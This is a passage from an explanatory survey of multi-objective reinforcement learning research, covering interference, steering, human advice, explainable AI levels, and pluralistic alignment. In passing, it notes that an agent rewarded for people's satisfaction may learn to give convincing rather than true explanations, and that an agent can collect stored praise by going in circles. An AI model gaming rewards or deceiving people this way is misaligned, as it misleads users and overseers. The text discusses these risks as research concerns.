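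Tercan and Prabhu (2024), who are outside the group, make a broader criticism in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning relies on an equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states after it, and this equation does not hold under TLO. The method therefore loses its usual guarantees, and they found that it can fail even on common control problems where the main objective is to reach a goal. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve the most important unmet objective without harming those ranked above it. Ding and colleagues also recommend exploring such methods, though these often produce policies that choose actions at random.

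### Value function interference

ESR has a different problem, because a Q-value stores only an average. Suppose an action leads to (10, 2) or (2, 10) with equal probability, and the utility is again the lower number. Either outcome is worth 2, but the agent stores the average, (6, 6), and values the action at 6. It may therefore reject an action that guarantees (5, 5), which is worth 5. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, including Dazeley, call this problem value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

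In the researchers' own test problem, averaging an action's results before calculating utility makes the better action look worse. Each result has three numbers, and its utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) at random, and both are worth 9. Their average, (7, −3, −3), is worth only 5, so the agent prefers an action that always gives (8, −3, −3), worth 7. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one of the trials ended with the wrong action.

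Interference can also occur in a completely predictable environment. Vamplew and colleagues changed the problem so that, after its first move, the agent itself chooses between the two outcomes worth 9 each. Q-learning normally breaks ties at random, so the estimate for that first move again drifts towards an average worth 5. The agent then takes the other path, worth 7.

As a remedy, they tested breaking ties the same way every time. With this rule, the agent chose the worse path in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. Since the rule also favoured the correct first move, they tried the opposite rule, which still produced 1,385 fewer failures. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the randomness.

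However, some settings still failed in every trial, probably because early estimates keep changing, which makes the agent switch between the two outcomes even without random tie-breaking. Making one outcome worse by just 0.0001 on the first objective led to the best policy in almost all trials. The remedy also does not address randomness in the environment.

For that, Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing the distribution of possible outcomes instead of their average. Another option is a scalar reward equal to the change in utility at each step, which avoids interference entirely. But the agent can then no longer learn policies for several utility functions together or explain its choices by objective, which are two of the main reasons for using a vector reward.

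### Related methods

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, including Dazeley, 2024) applies utility functions to problems with only one reward. An agent gathering a shared resource could have a utility of −|10 − x|, where *x* is the amount it collects. Ten units is ideal, and taking more makes the result worse. The agent could learn policies for several targets at once and let the user choose among them. The choice between SER and ESR matters here too. An agent that collects 0 or 20 units with equal probability is ideal under SER, because its average is 10, but does badly under ESR, because it misses the target by 10 every time.

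Steering can reach the same averages as the mixture policies described earlier, without choosing at random. If the target is an average of eight minutes and one bump, the delivery robot keeps a running average and chooses whichever route moves it towards the target. After a trip through the lobby, it goes outside twice, which brings the average exactly to the target. In *Steering Approaches to Pareto-Optimal Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vamplew, Dazeley and five colleagues found that steering performed substantially better than fixed policies.

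Vector values also complicate exploration. A common method, softmax, tries actions with higher estimated values more often, but TLO ranks actions without giving each one a single value. In *Softmax Exploration Strategies for Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale adapted softmax. One version compares every pair of actions and uses the number of others each action beats in place of its value. Agents with several objectives may also need to explore more than ordinary agents, which makes interference more likely.

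Finally, Q-learning tends to overestimate returns. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, linear weighting still ranks the actions correctly, but TLO may not. In the interference paper, Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a submarine that must reach a treasure within 13 time steps. One route takes 14, but adding 2.5 to every estimate makes it appear to meet the limit, so TLO ranks it first instead of eighth.

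Dazeley worked with Adrian Ly and others on overestimation in single-objective learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network. It can reduce overestimation by adding up actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate, but a poorly chosen number of steps can make it perform worse. *Elastic Step DQN* (2024) varies the number according to how similar the visited states are. On several standard test problems, it performed better than versions with a fixed number of steps. It also performed better than Double DQN and Averaged DQN, two other methods designed to reduce overestimation.

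## Human advice, explanations and differing values

The agents described so far learn from rewards designers write in advance. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person also watches the agent learn and gives it advice. Adam Bignold, Dazeley and others treat this as one case of *assisted reinforcement learning*, which covers any outside information an agent uses, whether it comes from a person, a database or another agent. Their framework covers the path from the information's source to the part of the agent it changes. The advice has to be translated into a form the agent can use, and it may be stored in a separate model.

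### Judging and recommending

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) used the framework to compare two kinds of advice. With *evaluative* advice, a person judges the agent's last action, and the agent adds the judgement to its reward. With *informative* advice, the person recommends the next action. Judging seems easier, since people can often recognise a mistake without knowing the solution, but a yes-or-no judgement carries only one bit of information, while a choice among eight actions carries three (log₂ 8).

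Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part, ten for each kind of advice. They helped with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. After a five-minute introduction that included the solution, each student watched the car learn and had about half a second at each step to press a key. They could stop when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

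The recommendations were correct 94.9% of the time and the judgements 48.5%, slightly worse than random guessing. Students who recommended actions also gave advice on 47% of steps, compared with 27% for those who judged. The gap in accuracy is far too large to be explained by chance, but the gap in frequency is less certain because its p-value is 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. Bignold and colleagues counted results as significant up to a p-value of 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their results.

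Reaction time probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. If a student presses "right" a moment late, the advice applies to the next step, where "right" is usually still the best action. But an untrained agent acts largely at random, so a late "no" often applies to a different action from the one the student meant. Wrong recommendations clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. The advantage of recommending may therefore be smaller in tasks that give people time to think.

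### Storing advice

People soon tire of repeating advice, so in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) had the agent store and reuse it. But an agent that always follows stored advice will repeat any mistake in it forever, and if praise is stored, the agent can keep collecting it as reward by going in circles. The researchers therefore had the agent follow stored advice 80% of the time at first, then less with each episode until it relied on its own estimates.

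They tested this with simulated advisers whose accuracy and frequency matched the students'. The adviser gave an average of 134,590 recommendations per experiment when the agent discarded each one after use. When the agent stored them, it needed only 255 and learned faster. An agent that stored judgements also learned faster than one without any help, even though more than half of the judgements were wrong. But when the accuracy of recommendations fell to 47%, the agent did worse by storing them, because it repeated bad advice more often than it would have received it.

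Another version stores advice as ripple-down rules, so that one correction can apply to many states. In Mountain Car, two rules (accelerate right when moving right, and otherwise accelerate left) replaced 254 separate recommendations and produced similar results. In a simulated driving task, two rules replaced 232 recommendations.

But writing a rule takes more thought than pressing a key, and Bignold and colleagues did not measure the time or effort involved. Their simulated advisers also had ready-made rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary people would write good ones. The car did worse with advisers who knew only about the bottom of the valley than with no advice, probably because the advice faded too slowly.

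### Levels of explanation

To give useful advice, a person needs some idea of why the agent acted as it did. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, distinguish five kinds of explanation. They took the idea from research on animals, which asks, for example, whether a monkey that raises the alarm is simply reacting to a snake or has some belief about what other monkeys will do. Suppose someone asks why a self-driving car didn't give way to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle:

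| Level | What it explains | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The response to immediate inputs | The car did not recognise a person with a bicycle. |
| Disposition | The agent's own goals, beliefs or memories | The car was staying in the right lane because its exit was close. |
| Social | The agent's model of what others think or intend | The car predicted that the pedestrian would give way. |
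| Cultural | The agent's model of what others expect of it | The car had right of way and predicted that the pedestrian would expect it to continue. |
| Reflective | How the system produced its explanation | The car shows how it made this prediction and why it chose this answer. |

Most research at the time dealt with reactive explanations. Engineers can use these to check whether a program that recognises tanks is relying on the tanks or on the shadows of trees. Disposition explanations matter little for an agent with one fixed goal, because the answer is always the same. An agent with several objectives can give a more informative answer, for example that it chose a slower route because that route was safer.

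Giving all the answers at once would be confusing, so Dazeley and colleagues propose a conversation. The system first checks the assumptions in the question. If the car never detected the pedestrian, it should say so immediately. Otherwise it starts with the highest relevant level, here the cultural one, and moves down as the person asks for more. The conversation ends when the person has no more questions or rejects the explanation.

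This makes the person's satisfaction the measure of success. Dazeley and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for satisfying people may learn to give convincing explanations instead of true ones. Their remedy is the reflective level of explanation, which should come directly from the system's computations and stay separate from its learning and rewards. But they admit that such an explanation may be harder to understand, and they expect organisations that want to deceive their customers to withhold it.

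The car example comes from a fatal accident involving an Uber test vehicle. According to the preliminary investigation, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the crash and, 1.3 seconds before it, determined that the car needed to brake hard. But the developers had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving. An explanation that covered only the car's perceptions and predictions would leave out this decision.

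### A causal framework

*Broad-XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI) is Dazeley's term for explanations that draw on several levels and several parts of a system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) adapt a psychological model of how people explain behaviour into a chain of seven kinds of cause and effect. For example, staff want the delivery robot to keep away from people at lunchtime (*expectation*). It detects a crowd in the lobby (*perception*), so it gives safety more priority (*disposition*), adopts the objective of avoiding bumps (*goal*) and goes around the outside (*action*). A delivery van blocks the path (*event*), and the parcel arrives late (*outcome*). The robot need not explain the whole chain, and "A van was in the way" may be enough.

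Their survey found that research on explaining reinforcement learning dealt almost entirely with perceptions and actions. A few researchers had begun to compare actions by objective, but the survey found no reinforcement learning systems that explained changes of disposition, outside events or the expectations of others.

The survey also describes a study by Anderson in which 124 non-experts tried to understand an agent. Those given explanations of both its perceptions and its actions understood it better than those given one kind or neither, but the combination took disproportionately more mental effort. This supports giving explanations in stages, although the study did not test Dazeley's conversational method.

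Later systems use language models to converse with users. In the first version of *Explanation Navigator* (2026), the language model interprets the question and separate explanation methods supply the content, which reduces the risk of invented answers. Its developers then interviewed users to find out which misunderstandings remained. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that much of this work still treats conversation as a way to deliver explanations, although timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings also affect what people take from them.

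### Explanations as probabilities

Francisco Cruz worked with Dazeley and Vamplew on robots that explain their actions by giving the probability of reaching their goal. In *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), a robot might explain that it went left because this gave it a 73.6% chance of success. Telling a visitor that turning left has a Q-value of 0.43 would explain very little. The researchers tested three ways of calculating the probability on simulated robots.

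The first method uses remembered episodes. If the robot turned left at a junction in 50 episodes and reached the goal in 40 of them, the estimated chance of success is 80%. This takes more memory as the environment grows, so the second method instead learns a probability for each action during training, alongside the Q-value. The third converts the Q-value itself into a probability, so the robot has nothing extra to store or learn.

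The third method is the cheapest, but there is reason to doubt that it is always faithful. Suppose the robot's only reward is *R* for reaching the goal, which is *n* steps away, and its chance of getting there is *p*. If γ is the discount for each step, then

Q = *p* × γⁿ × *R*

The Q-value therefore depends on both the chance of success and the length of the route. With γ at 0.9, a ten-step route that always succeeds has a Q-value of 0.35*R*, while a two-step route that works 60% of the time has 0.49*R*. Any conversion that assigns higher probabilities to higher Q-values will make the second route appear more likely to succeed. The problem is smaller when routes are of similar length or γ is close to 1. The other two methods avoid it, but their estimates can be out of date if the robot's policy has changed since it collected the experience.

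### Adjusting to one person

An agent that takes advice and explains itself well still needs to know whose wishes to follow. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose using vector rewards for *pluralistic alignment*, or designing AI to serve people whose values differ. They want an agent to balance several values, let users change the balance and take a whole group's preferences into account.

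An agent can learn many policies in advance so that users can change the balance between objectives. In the *review-and-adjust* cycle from the 2021 practical guide, the user reviews the results of one policy and picks another if the first is unsuitable. In *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), Deakin researcher Hadassah Harland and her co-authors, including Vamplew and Dazeley, suggest that the agent should do the reviewing, using signs such as the user's facial expressions or tone of voice.

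Suppose a cleaning robot has learned three policies. It starts with a weight of 1 for cleaning and 0.4 for avoiding disruption, so it chooses the policy that cleans most thoroughly.

| Policy | Cleaning | Disruption | Score with weight 0.4 | Score with weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | −6 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Moderate | 8 | −2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Quiet | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The user, who is on the phone, complains. Harland and colleagues give an example of a formula that converts such a reaction into a change of preference for each objective *i*:

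Δᵢ = αᵢ × ζ × (observed rewardᵢ − ideal rewardᵢ) − τᵢ

Here ζ is the user's reaction, which is negative if the user is displeased, αᵢ sets the size of the change, and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose ζ is −1, α is 0.1, the threshold is 0, and the ideal values are 10 for cleaning and −1 for disruption. Cleaning is already ideal, so its weight stays the same. Disruption is 5 points worse than ideal, so its weight rises by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. The moderate policy now has the highest score, so the robot switches to it without further training.

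An earlier agent by Harland, Dazeley and others (2023) also apologises. As Vamplew and colleagues describe it, the agent observes the user after each action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and selects a policy that fits them.

The robot could easily misread the complaint, since the user may have been frowning at the phone call or because the robot had frightened the cat. If nobody made the cat's welfare an objective, none of the three policies will reliably protect it, though repeated complaints might alert the designers to the omission. Harland and colleagues also point out that the agent can adapt only after it has behaved badly, which may be acceptable for a noisy cleaner but not for a robot that can injure someone. Impatient users could push an agent towards faster, more dangerous policies, so it would be sensible to set a fixed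 safety threshold that complaints cannot lower. No experiment has yet shown that the 2024 proposal resolves these concerns.

### Settling disputes between people

The adaptive agent can store a separate profile for each user, but this doesn't help when two people in the same room want different things. One option is to treat each person's utility as an objective and combine them with a rule for fairness. Suppose policy A is worth 9 to one resident and 1 to another, while policy B is worth 5 and 4. Policy A has the higher total, but Vamplew and colleagues discuss two rules that would choose B:

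- The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, A scores 3.7 and B scores 4.3.
- Nash social welfare multiplies the *n* people's utilities and takes the *n*th root. A scores 3 and B scores about 4.5.

The rules can disagree if people use different scales, a problem that also arose in the Manifund proposal. If the second resident's numbers were a tenth as large, the Gini function would choose A, but Nash social welfare would still choose B.

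Someone still has to choose the rule and decide whose interests count and which objectives to include. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the objectives must cover everything any affected person considers relevant. They think writing one utility function for everybody in advance would be very difficult, and that it might just represent average preferences and neglect minorities. People could instead vote on the learned policies, but this takes time and has the familiar problems of voting systems. With the multi-objective approach, people can see the available compromises more clearly, but the approach doesn't determine which is fair.

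Other researchers have applied parts of this approach to language models. Rame and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each objective, then blend the copies' weights to get the balance a user wants. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues use 19 objectives, including honesty, safety and length, and vary their importance with the context. Wu and colleagues train separate reward models for accuracy, relevance and completeness, but combine the rewards linearly, which may rule out some compromises.

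These systems are much larger than the group's own test problems, but in 2024 Vamplew and colleagues knew of none that balanced several values and also several people's views of those values. One obstacle is data. The PRISM dataset records how people rate a model's answers on qualities such as safety and creativity, and how much each quality matters to them, but it is entirely in English and comes from online workers. Another obstacle is the number of objectives, since most multi-objective methods are efficient with only two to four. One well-known theory of human values lists ten, and giving each affected person an objective could require far more.
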